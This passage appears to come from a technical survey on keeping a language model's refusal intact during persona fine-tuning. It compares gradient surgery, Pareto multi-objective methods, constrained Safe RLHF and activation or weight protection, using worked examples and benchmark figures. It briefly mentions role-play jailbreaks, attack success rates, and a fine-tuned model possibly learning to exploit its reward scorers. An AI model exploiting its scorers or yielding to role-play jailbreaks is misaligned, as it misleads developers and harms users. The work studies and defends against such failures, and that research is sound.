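| Project both, as in PCGrad | 66% | 22% |
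| Project one at random | 92% | 4% |

These differences are hard to explain by the direction of the updates. For any pair of conflicting gradients, the average of the two possible random updates lies halfway between the plain sum and the PCGrad update, yet the random choice gave far higher accuracy than either. Gao and colleagues say that projecting only one gradient avoids shrinking the update, but in the example the PCGrad update is the longest, at 3.6 compared with 3.2 or 3.4. An accuracy of 59% is also very low for a task with two possible answers, and Yi and colleagues kept about 94% on this task just by mixing in safety examples. Something specific to NeuronGuard's demanding safety loss may have disrupted the plain sum, so the result is weak evidence about surgery in general.

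*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses projection for the opposite purpose, to protect a model's abilities while it learns to be safe. It computes one gradient for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, then removes from each safety gradient its component in the plane those two span. Unlike PCGrad, it does this whether or not the gradients conflict. If a persona method worked this way with t = (3, 1) and s = (1, 1), it would turn t into (1, −1) and discard a change that would also have improved safety. However, the protected loss should stay constant to first order, and the method doesn't need to test for conflict.

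Preference training for safety lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at following instructions from 67.3% to 41.2%, but only to 63.8% with projection. However, projection also lowered the model's StrongREJECT score (higher means safer here) from 97.7 to 85.9, so some of the removed gradient had evidently been useful for safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, projection raised the StrongREJECT score from 63.6 to 72.6 and left accuracy at following instructions almost unchanged (63.4% against 63.2%).

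Further tests on Qwen show that the protection can be narrow. Projecting against the helpfulness gradient alone gave a score of 1.94% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, compared with 3.17% for the truthfulness gradient alone. The protected directions also became outdated during training. Recomputing them every five steps gave 3.35%, whereas computing them only once gave 1.50%, no better than no projection (1.57%).

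### The guarantee for a small step

SafeGrad's protection can be derived from the first-order identity. Let u = t′ + ρs be the update, with t′ = t when there is no conflict. Since t′ · s is never negative,

S(θ − hu) − S(θ) ≈ −h (t′ · s + ρ‖s‖²) ≤ −hρ‖s‖².

If ρ is positive and s is not zero, a small enough step therefore lowers the safety loss S. This is guaranteed with exact gradients and plain gradient descent, but only for the loss computed on the chosen safety examples.

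How small the step must be depends on curvature. If the safety loss curves upward at a rate of at most β, its change is at most

−h (s · u) + ½βh²‖u‖².

In the example, s · u = 2 and ‖u‖² = 10. With β = 1 the safety loss falls for any step size below 0.4, and with β = 10 the limit drops to 0.04.

Without the added safety gradient, no such margin exists. If ρ = 0 and the gradients conflict, s · u is zero, so any upward curvature along the step raises the loss. For t′ = (2, 2), β = 1 and h = 0.1, the rise is up to 0.04. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of bound in *UP-MOPD*, so they guarantee only that the loss does not rise to first order. Small steps still help over a whole run, because halving the step size and doubling the number of steps covers the same distance but roughly halves the total rise the bound permits. This argument requires recomputing s at every step, because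 the safety gradient can change direction as the weights move.

SafeGrad's guarantee fails on the first step because the gradient of its KL loss is zero. With no safety gradient to project against, SafeGrad makes an ordinary task update. Any resulting change in the model's answers to the safety prompts raises the loss, so from the second step onwards the safety gradient can move the model back towards its original answers.

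### Noisy batches

A real safety gradient comes from a batch, so it equals the true gradient plus noise. Suppose the noise is at right angles to both t and s. Projecting against the noisy gradient then removes only a fraction of the true conflict, equal to

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖noise‖²).

This fraction is also the expected cosine between the gradients of two independent safety batches. If that cosine is 0.4, each projection removes 40% of the conflict, and the dot product in the example rises only from −2 to −1.2. The added safety gradient does not have this problem, because its average over many batches is the true gradient.

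Noise can also hide a conflict altogether. Suppose half the safety batches give (0, 1) and the other half give (−2, 1), which average to the true gradient of (−1, 1). The first gradient has a positive dot product with t = (3, 1), so SafeGrad leaves t unchanged and uses (3, 2) as its update. A step of 0.1 then raises the true safety loss by 0.1. The second gradient gives an update of (−1, 3), and the same step lowers the loss by 0.4. The loss still falls on average, but an individual step is no longer guaranteed to reduce it. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses PCGrad to train tool-using agents, likewise does not claim steady improvement when steps are finite or gradients are estimates.

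### Adam can reintroduce the conflict

Yu and colleagues recommend passing the projected gradient to whatever optimiser the developer already uses, including Adam. SafeGrad's published algorithm ends in a plain gradient step, but Yi and colleagues trained their models with AdamW. Both optimisers rescale the gradient, so it may no longer be at right angles to s.

If the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the task gradient is (0, −2), they conflict, and projection turns the task gradient into (1, −1). If Adam then multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 1, the result is (0.1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is −0.9. The task part of a step of size h then raises the safety loss by 0.9h. This is less than the 2h increase from the unprojected gradient, but without Adam's scaling the projected gradient would cause no increase.

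Whether the added safety gradient makes up for this depends on ρ. After the same rescaling, the gradient is (0.1, 1), which lowers the safety loss by 1.1ρh. With ρ = 1, the safety loss falls by 0.2h overall, and with ρ = 0.5 it rises by 0.35h. Adam's momentum is also a problem because it carries over earlier gradients, which were at right angles to earlier safety gradients and not to the current one. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, regardless of either objective.

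The size of the leak depends on how unevenly Adam rescales the entries. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves a bound on the leak that shrinks to zero as the rescaling becomes uniform. Chen and colleagues measured the leak in a method that removes refusal-related directions from the gradients of harmless requests. After AdamW's rescaling, 3.6% to 4.7% of the gradient's length lay in the refusal directions, which was 84% to 89% less than without projection. They measured only the effect of rescaling, without momentum. The two-weight example, at 63%, is an extreme case. A leak of 4% may still be harmful, because even SafeGrad's cosines for fully harmful data reached only −0.16.

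Zhu and colleagues compared gradients with AdamW updates while training one model to imitate both a medical and a general teacher. In 1.65% of 1,391 steps, the combined gradient appeared harmless to both objectives, but the update would have raised one of the losses. In another 8.34%, the gradient appeared to conflict with an objective but the update would have raised neither loss, so correcting the gradient would have been unnecessary. These gradients had not been projected, and most probably had some margin before they conflicted with either objective. A projected gradient has no margin, so AdamW's rescaling can more easily turn it into an update that conflicts with safety, unless the method also adds a safety gradient.

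Their remedy is to project the update AdamW proposes instead of the gradient. In the example, AdamW's proposed task step is h × (−0.1, 1), and projecting it gives h × (−0.55, 0.55). This leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order and still lowers the task loss by 1.1h. Across eight tests of medical and general ability, the average score was 59.13 with no projection, 59.00 with gradient projection and 60.03 with update projection. The gain is small, and none of the tests measured refusal. But the method restores the first-order guarantee for the step the model actually takes, so it would suit persona training with AdamW better than SafeGrad's published version.

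### What changes when the task is a persona

No published experiment appears to test gradient surgery on persona data. Yi and colleagues tested it on sentiment, news topics and mathematics, and Gao and colleagues added grammatical judgement. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* cites SaRFT, by Zhao and colleagues, as work on the risks of role-play training, but SaRFT adds a penalty to the loss and does not project gradients.

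Gradient surgery changes the update only when the gradients conflict. If t · s is zero or positive, c is zero and SafeGrad's update is t + ρs, an ordinary weighted sum. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 on benign data, so with a fixed set of refusals as the safety target, projection might rarely be needed for a mild persona. Any protection would then come from the added safety gradient. With the KL loss, conflict is almost certain after the first step, so projection slows every kind of change, including harmless changes in the wording of a refusal.

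The other limit is the coverage of the safety data. Suppose a model has three weights and its persona gradient is (3, 1, −2). The gradient for refusing requests is (−1, 1, 0) when they are plainly worded and (0, 0, 1) when the user addresses the same requests to the character. If SafeGrad uses only the plain requests, with ρ = 1, its update is (1, 3, −2). A step of 0.1 lowers the safety loss on plain requests by 0.2 but raises it by 0.2 on requests to the character. Ordinary persona training would cause the same rise, and the measured safety loss misses it because only plain requests are measured.

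Evidence from related methods suggests that this gap is real. Xiao and colleagues found that safety examples in mixed styles left much of the damage from legal-document training, whereas examples in the matching format removed it. Bosco and Srinivasan got a similar result when they steered activations during a role-play jailbreak. The model still gave harmful answers in 38.0% of cases when they only strengthened refusal, and in 17.5% when they also suppressed the persona.

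The obvious remedy is to include harmful requests addressed to the character in the safety data. With a cross-entropy loss, the target answers could be refusals in the character's voice. A KL loss needs more care, because the original model would normally refuse in a neutral assistant's voice, and staying close to that answer conflicts with learning the persona. A developer could give the original model a description of the character and use its in-character refusals as the reference, after checking that it does refuse. This check would be essential for a character like Freddy Krueger, whose description may itself weaken refusal.

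## Weighted sums and Pareto methods

SafeGrad is equivalent to a weighted sum that puts more weight on safety whenever the gradients conflict. Pareto methods also recompute their weights during training, but they search for a step that improves every objective at once. They come from multi-objective optimisation, where a compromise is considered good if no objective can be improved without making another worse.

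### Pareto optimal and Pareto stationary models

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no achievable model dominates it, and the results of all such models form the Pareto front. Four of the LLaMA-3-8B models that Zhao and colleagues tested show how this works for role-play and refusal:

| Model | Role-play score | Refusal rate |
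|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.50 | 95.06% |
| Ordinary training, all weights | 26.62 | 72.97% |
| Ordinary training, LoRA | 27.62 | 83.32% |
| SaRFT, LoRA | 26.38 | 93.55% |

Ordinary LoRA training dominates ordinary training of all the weights because it scores higher on both measures. No other model in the table dominates another. The original model is the worst at role-play, but no model dominates it because it refuses most often.

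Nobody can compare a model with every other achievable model, so training methods are designed to reach Pareto stationarity, a weaker property than Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto stationary if no small step improves every objective to first order. For a persona gradient t and a safety gradient s, this means that αt + (1 − α)s = 0 for some α between 0 and 1, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero. When the losses are smooth, every Pareto optimal model is Pareto stationary, but a stationary model can be far from optimal.

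### The minimum-norm direction

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest vector that it can make by averaging the gradients. For two objectives, it chooses the α between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖αt + (1 − α)s‖²

and takes a step against the result. If the shortest vector is zero, the model is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets out, a small enough step improves both objectives.

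In the earlier example, t = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1), so the weighted average is (4α − 1, 1). This is shortest when α = 0.25, so the persona has a weight of 0.25 and safety has a weight of 0.75. The resulting vector is (0, 1). Its dot product with each gradient is 1, so a step of 0.1 lowers both losses by 0.1, whereas the unweighted sum improves only the persona.

The vector (0, 1) is a quarter of t + 3s, so MGDA moves in the same direction here as a weighted sum with ρ = 3. *MAdam* (2026) makes the general point that MGDA, PCGrad and similar methods are weighted sums whose weights change at every step. With MGDA, the developer doesn't have to choose the weights, but also can't use them to prioritise safety.

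MGDA can almost stop persona training when a model is already safe. The safety gradient may then be short, and the shortest average can never be longer than the shorter of the two gradients. For example, if s shrinks to (−0.1, 0.1), MGDA gives safety 98% of the weight, and a step of 0.1 lowers each loss by only about 0.0015. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) also describes standard MGDA as often over-prioritising objectives with small gradients.

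If the safety gradient is exactly zero, the model is already Pareto stationary and MGDA does not update it. This happens at the start of persona training when the safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model. It also happens in the two-weight example that illustrates the theory of Springer and colleagues. MGDA would stay at the starting point (0, 0) there, even though raising the first weight to 1 would lower the persona loss by 0.5 without affecting safety. In a real run, noise would keep the measured safety gradient above zero and Adam would enlarge the small steps, so the model would move, but largely in directions set by the noise.

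### Conflict-averse gradient descent

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from the average gradient and searches for the update that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. It considers only updates whose distance from the average gradient is at most c times that gradient's length, where c is a fixed constant.

In the example, the average gradient is (1, 1), and a step of 0.1 along it lowers the persona loss by 0.4 and leaves the safety loss unchanged. With c = 0.5, CAGrad changes the update to (0.5, 1.5), which lowers the persona loss by 0.3 and the safety loss by 0.1. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), CAGrad matches equal weighting when c = 0 and approaches MGDA as c grows very large. If c is below 1, the update is zero only when the average gradient is zero, so CAGrad can still learn a persona when the safety gradient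 is zero.

### Versions for language models

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, which addresses MGDA's bias towards short gradients. Its main version divides each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest average. With the short safety gradient of (−0.1, 0.1), a step of 0.1 lowers the persona loss by 0.087 and the safety loss by 0.004, so training no longer stalls. If the safety gradient were exactly zero, the method would have to divide by zero.

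Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, two other models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The table gives average scores on about 8,200 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and the share of answers judged harmless.

| Training objective | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
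|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Both, with MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| Both, with GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

GAPO dominates MGDA here, but about one in six of its answers was still harmful. The models that scored the answers were also used in training, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to exploit their mistakes. GPT-4o also rated GAPO above the untuned model on a smaller set of prompts. Li and colleagues computed the weights from only the last layer's gradients to save memory, so a step that should improve both objectives based on those gradients may not do so for the whole model.

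*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an answer scored than expected. For each answer, PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and uses the smallest across the objectives. An answer with advantages of 2 and 0.5 on two objectives counts as 0.5, and one with 2 and −1 counts as zero. The convergence proof leaves out the average over answers. For a single answer, the two objectives' gradients are multiples of the same vector, but over a batch they can point in different directions. It is therefore unclear whether the proof covers real training.

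He and Maghsudi paired a preference for long answers with positive sentiment on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with humour on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, and with harmlessness on LLaMA-2-7B. On the smallest model, PAMA beat a weighted sum on both sentiment (2.32 against 1.62) and length (1.42 against 1.23). On LLaMA-2, PAMA had the best harmlessness score, at 0.44 against −0.13 for the weighted sum and −0.28 for a variant of MGDA. But it had the worst length score, at 3.14 against 5.35 for the weighted sum and 9.08 for the MGDA variant. He and Maghsudi present this as a successful balance, yet none of the three methods beat another on both scores. Each of the two larger experiments used a single random seed.

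*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RACO, which applies CAGrad to preference training. The developer sets a weight for each objective, and RACO caps the objective's weight in CAGrad's correction at that value. Suppose the developer sets weights of 0.8 for the persona and 0.2 for safety, and CAGrad's correction would use 0.3 and 0.7. RACO cuts the 0.7 to 0.2, so the correction favours the persona 60 to 40 instead of favouring safety 70 to 30. This respects the developer's weights, but it could weaken the protection of refusal in a persona run that gives safety a low weight.

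Chen and colleagues tested how RACO trades off quality against brevity or faithfulness in summaries, and helpfulness against harmlessness. They used Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-3 models with four to eight billion parameters. RACO generally gave better trade-offs than a weighted sum and than AMoPO, another method that trains directly on preferences. GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's answers with those of both alternatives. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53.0% and 76.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. When harmlessness had the 0.8 weight, RACO's win rate was as low as 43.4%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to it giving up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

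### Helpfulness is not persona quality

None of these experiments trained a persona. In the helpfulness data, the more helpful answer to a question can also be the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a question about how to become a serial killer, where a detailed answer counts as more helpful and a refusal as less harmful. Persona data, by contrast, usually contain no harmful requests, so any conflict with safety arises only through shared weights.

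The conflict is even more direct in the summary data, where the better summary for quality was the worse one for brevity in 60% of Chen and colleagues' examples. Their preference loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant and Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. Reversing the preference changes the sign of Δ, so the two objectives' gradients point in exactly opposite directions and no step can improve both objectives on that pair.

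Persona and refusal do not have to oppose each other in this way, since a model can refuse in character. A Pareto method might so have more room to improve both in persona training than it did on these data. But the method would also start from a model with a much smaller safety gradient than Mistral-7B, which gave harmless answers only 69% of the time.

### What Pareto stationarity guarantees

He and Maghsudi prove that their method converges to a Pareto stationary point, and Chen and colleagues prove the same for RACO. Training on an ordinary weighted sum of persona loss and safety loss, T + ρS, also leads to such a point. It settles where the gradients satisfy t + ρs = 0, and dividing by 1 + ρ gives the condition for Pareto stationarity. Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO's end points are stationary points of the plain weighted loss.

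Persona training with no safety term can also produce a Pareto stationary model. At a minimum of the persona loss, t is zero, so no small step improves the persona and the model is stationary however unsafe it has become. In the two-weight example, the starting model and the fully trained model are both Pareto stationary, with safety losses of 0 and 22.2 respectively. Pareto stationarity therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum refusal rate.

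Pareto optimality does not determine which trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness are acceptable. In Li and colleagues' comparison, no model dominates the one trained only for helpfulness, which gave 38.88% harmless answers, or the one trained only for harmlessness, which gave 99.48%. A developer has to decide which trade-offs are acceptable before Pareto optimality can help in choosing a model.

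MGDA's path protects safety more than its end point does. With exact gradients and small enough steps, neither loss rises at any step, so the final safety loss cannot exceed the original one. A weighted sum with a small ρ does not guarantee this. But MGDA's guarantee depends on conditions that language-model training rarely meets. According to the survey, the convergence results for MGDA and CAGrad apply only to training with full gradients instead of batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover batches and provides no guarantee for data outside the training set.

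### Setting a limit on harm

A constrained objective lets the developer state how much safety loss is acceptable. Persona training would then minimise the persona loss while keeping the safety loss below that limit. In the two-weight example, a limit of 0.5 gives weights of 1.05 and −0.1, and the persona loss falls by 0.55, compared with 0.67 without a limit. A weighted sum with ρ = 0.0425 reaches the same point, but a developer would have no reason to guess that value.

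Dai and colleagues use this approach in Safe RLHF. Human annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm. One model learns to predict a helpfulness reward, and another predicts a cost, which is positive for harmful answers. Dai and colleagues would ideally keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead. Training maximises

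average reward − λ × average cost,

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and safety gets more weight. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

Three rounds of this training cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added successful attacks to the training prompts, so the constraint accounts for only part of the improvement.

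A limit on average cost still permits harmful answers. If a refusal has a cost of −2 and a harmful answer has a cost of 10, a model that gives harmful answers to one request in six and refuses the rest has an average cost of zero. A stricter limit would reduce this share, but good answers could still offset bad ones.

The limit also depends on how accurate the cost model is. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe. It might do worse on refusals in the voice of a pirate or a villain, which look different from its training data. As with gradient surgery, the protection covers only the kinds of request that the developer includes in training. Safe RLHF also handles only single exchanges, not longer role-play conversations.

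Finally, training may fail to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet it. A separate test can provide some assurance. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, a developer can be 95% confident that its rate of failing to refuse requests from the same source is below about 0.3%.

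A safety limit that is too lenient has little effect. When Li and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Mistral-7B, the share of harmless answers barely changed, from 69.24% to 68.35%. They suspect that the model nearly met the limit from the start, so λ fell quickly and safety received little weight. A limit set before persona training would need to reflect the original model's high refusal rate. Otherwise, training could make the model less safe until it reached the limit.

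In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Their method can put more weight on the worst answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, a version that did so gave safe answers to 97% of test prompts, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but its answers tended to be less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini preferred the new version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The constraint adds up the improvements over a reference model and leaves out any part of the distribution that gets worse, so it does not by itself guarantee that the worst answers improve. Chittepu and colleagues report that such worsening typically approaches zero late in training.

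### Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

Kurin et al. (2022) and Xin et al. (2022) reported that well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat more complex multi-task methods. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian et al. (2023) accepted those findings as valuable but showed that weighted sums cannot reach every Pareto optimal model.

Minimising a weighted sum of the persona and safety losses can miss a Pareto optimal model. Suppose only three models are achievable, with persona and safety losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third model is Pareto optimal because neither of the others dominates it. But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the others has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of weights selects the third model.

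Changing λ during training does not solve this problem either. A limit of 0.6 on the safety loss rules out the first model and makes the balanced one the best remaining model. But for any fixed λ, one of the extreme models has the lowest combined loss, so a method like Safe RLHF could alternate between them.

Hu and colleagues found the same kind of gap in small linear networks with too few hidden units for all their tasks. They trained a network with one hidden unit to predict the forces in three joints of a robot arm, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The resulting models clustered around solutions favouring one or two of the tasks, whereas MGDA found balanced solutions.

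This result is less relevant to persona and refusal, because they are only two objectives. Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front in such a network if reversing the signs of some tasks' predictions can remove every negative correlation between tasks. With two tasks, reversing the signs for one is always enough, so the gap cannot occur in that setting. They also show that if a network has enough capacity to fit every task perfectly, any set of positive weights reaches the same solution. Neither result rules out a gap in a language model, which is non-linear and may be unable to minimise both losses at once.

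Hu and colleagues suggest another way to fill such gaps, which is to choose between two models at random for each input. Using each extreme model half the time would give average losses of (0.5, 0.5), both lower than the balanced model's. But this would be dangerous for refusal, because a user could repeat a harmful request until the less safe model answered.

Recent experiments on language models do not settle the dispute. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which weighted sums did as well as specialised methods or better. Li and colleagues compared a weighted sum with a version of GAPO that accepts user-chosen weights, at four settings each. GAPO did better when the weights were fairly even, and the weighted sum did slightly better when they strongly favoured one objective. A developer who puts refusal first would probably weight it heavily, and GAPO had no advantage at such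 settings.

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one objective for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. This is some evidence for adjusting the weight during training, although the grid was coarse. He and Maghsudi report no such search for PAMA. Their MGDA baseline also kept the negative advantages that PAMA discards, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

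Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a Pareto method. RACO outperformed the weighted sum across five weights and several models, but they tuned c, a setting the weighted sum does not have, for each model family. RACO's theoretical end points are stationary for the same weighted loss, so its advantage must come from the path it takes or from where training stops, not from reaching a kind of solution that weighted sums exclude.

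The main practical objection to weighted sums is that finding good weights takes many training runs. This matters less for personas because, with only two objectives, there is one ratio to choose. Training one of Zhao and colleagues' characters takes only about fifty updates, so a developer could try ten values of ρ in about 500 updates, each with an added batch of safety examples. If a Pareto method achieved better role-play than these runs at the same refusal rate, over several random seeds, that would show a meaningful advantage for personas.

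## Other methods for keeping refusal during fine-tuning

Gradient surgery and Pareto methods protect refusal by adjusting how the persona and safety gradients combine. Other methods keep a share of refusals in the training data, or hold some of the weights or part of the activations fixed during fine-tuning. The table compares the main ones.

| Method | What it preserves | Tested on persona training? | Persona quality measured? | Assurance |
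|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | Refusals in the data | Yes, characters | Yes | Benchmarks |
| Lisa | Closeness to safety-trained weights | No | No | Benchmarks, convergence theorem |
| SPPFT | Safety-related layers | Yes, characters | Yes | Benchmarks |
| Safe LoRA | Direction of the weight change | None known | None known | Benchmarks |
| RefusalGuard | Activations linked to refusal | No | No | Benchmarks |
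| KL penalty on task data | Output probabilities | No | Unwanted traits only | Benchmarks |
| Safe-Role Internalization | A safe character's values | Only the safe role itself | Consistency only | Benchmarks |
| Persona-Invariant Alignment | The same safety decision for every persona | No, prompted personas | Yes | Benchmarks, bound on a related quantity |

Neither the theorem nor the bound says anything about the refusal rate itself.

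### Adding refusals to the data

The simplest approach is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made LLaMA substantially safer with little loss on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the model refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Later studies call this method SafeInstr and use it as a baseline.

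In later tests, SafeInstr preserved less refusal than SaRFT when Zhao and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on characters, and it did far worse than SafeGrad when a quarter of the training data was harmful.

A mismatch in style may explain the weak result on characters. Refusals written in an assistant's neutral voice might not teach a model to refuse when it plays Gaston, just as general safety examples left gaps that SafeStyle's style-matched examples closed. Zhao and colleagues did not test refusals written in character.

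### Alternating between safety and task data

*Lisa* (lazy safety alignment; Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on safety data and on customer data, by default for 100 steps and then 900. With so few safety steps, the weights drifted too far towards the customer's task in each cycle. In both phases, Lisa therefore adds a penalty of ρ/2 times the squared distance between the current weights and those at the end of the previous phase.

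Suppose a model has one weight, w, with a safety loss of w²/2 and a task loss of (w − 1)²/2. If each phase runs to completion without the penalty, w alternates between 0 and 1, and every cycle ends at 1, where the safety loss is 0.5. With the penalty at ρ = 2, w eventually alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and each cycle ends with a safety loss of 0.18.

By the theorem, if ρ is large enough and some technical conditions hold, the safety gradient at the end of the safety phase and the task gradient at the end of the task phase eventually sum to zero. In the example they are 0.4 and −0.4. But the sum is also zero for the unpenalised swing between 0 and 1, because each phase ends at its own minimum, where its gradient is zero. The theorem therefore shows that training settles down, but not that the resulting model is safe.

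The main tests used Llama-2-7B and 5,000 training examples for classifying sentiment. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flagged as unsafe.

| Method | No harmful training data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 33.8 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Alternating, no penalty | 34.3 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
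| Lisa | 34.9 | 40.2 | 43.6 |

Lisa worked best when the data contained harmful examples, though it lowered accuracy by about half a point and increased training time by 8%. It made no difference on clean data, where there was hardly any damage to prevent. Huang and colleagues did their own safety training on a pretrained model, and about 34% of its answers were still unsafe even after further training on safety data alone. A well-aligned chat model refuses much more reliably to begin with, so fine-tuning can remove more of its refusal.

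Used alone, without safety data, the penalty reduced unsafe answers to 31.4% on clean data and 32.3% with 10% harmful data, both lower than with Lisa, but accuracy fell to about 88%. SaRFT also gets most of its benefit from keeping the model near its original behaviour. The fall in accuracy suggests that a model kept close to its starting weights may not learn a persona well.

### Freezing layers and projecting weight changes

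SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), a 2024 method, looks for the block of adjacent middle layers that matters most for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It freezes those layers and trains the rest. In the same character tests, it also preserved less refusal than SaRFT.

Even when a layer's weights are frozen, its behaviour can change because changes in earlier layers alter its input. Later layers can also stop using its output. If role-play training causes the late-layer routing failure that Guo and colleagues describe, SPPFT protects the wrong part of the network. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which harmful fine-tuning broke refusal even though safety-critical weights were frozen.

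Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects the weights after fine-tuning. For each layer, it subtracts the unaligned model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights and uses the difference to define an alignment subspace. When a layer's LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto this subspace, Safe LoRA replaces the update with the projection. It needs no safety data or extra training, but it needs the weights of both models.

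Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies in the subspace of directions safety training used, whereas gradient surgery removes the part that opposes safety. An update of −V would undo safety training completely, but it lies entirely within that subspace, so an exact projection would leave it unchanged. The method can therefore work only if fine-tuning damages safety mostly through changes outside the subspace, which is an empirical question. It could also discard much of a persona, because a new voice may need changes in directions that safety training didn't use.

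### Protecting activations

*RefusalGuard* leaves all the original weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations at chosen layers. Before training, it identifies a few directions in each of these layers that carry the original model's refusals. If h is an activation, h̃ the edited version and P the projection onto the refusal directions, the training loss is

task loss + λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²,

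averaged over the edited positions. For example, if refusal lies along the first of two axes, an edit of (0.5, 2) adds 0.25λ to the loss. The large change along the second axis is free.

The paper mostly tests the method on ten harmful training examples, but its results on benign data are more relevant to personas. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on AdvBench and accuracy on the trained task, both in per cent, first for ordinary LoRA and then for RefusalGuard.

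| Model and training data | ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school mathematics | 42.0 → 5.0 | 78.0 → 74.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 36.0 → 3.5 | 81.0 → 79.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.0 → 4.0 | 79.2 → 77.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0 → 4.8 | 82.7 → 80.4 |

A separate experiment shows that frozen weights alone do not explain the improvement. Activation editing raised LLaMA's ASR from 7% to 41% with λ = 0, but only to 12% with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the ASR after training was 7%, the same as before. The average utility score fell from 78.1% at λ = 0 to 77.2% at λ = 0.1 and 74.9% at λ = 0.5.

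Another measure in the same tests casts doubt on the size of the benefit. After mathematics training, LLaMA with RefusalGuard reportedly refused 96.5% of AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers were rated at or near the highest level of harmfulness. These figures cannot both be right if refusals are harmless. RefusalGuard reduced the share of answers rated this harmful only from 42% with LoRA to 24%.

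The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Its effect carries over to harmful requests if fine-tuning shifts their activations in the same permitted directions, but later layers could still turn a permitted shift into a loss of refusal. The paper notes that directions at right angles may not have independent effects.

The penalty might block part of what a model has to learn to adopt a persona. The compliant persona that Zhong and Li studied partly opposed the refusal direction, so an edit towards it would incur the penalty, while a change in vocabulary might not. RefusalGuard's tests also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so its low attack success rates may partly reflect overcaution.

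### Changing the training objective

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives on data about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. All runs used LoRA with the same settings, and the amount of training ranged from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Besides ordinary supervised fine-tuning, they tested:

- DPO, a preference method, with unsafe answers among the rejected ones.
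- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which labels each training prompt, for example as safe or unsafe.
- Inoculation prompting, which inserts an explicit request for bad behaviour into half the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it.
- KL regularization, which penalises divergence from the original model.

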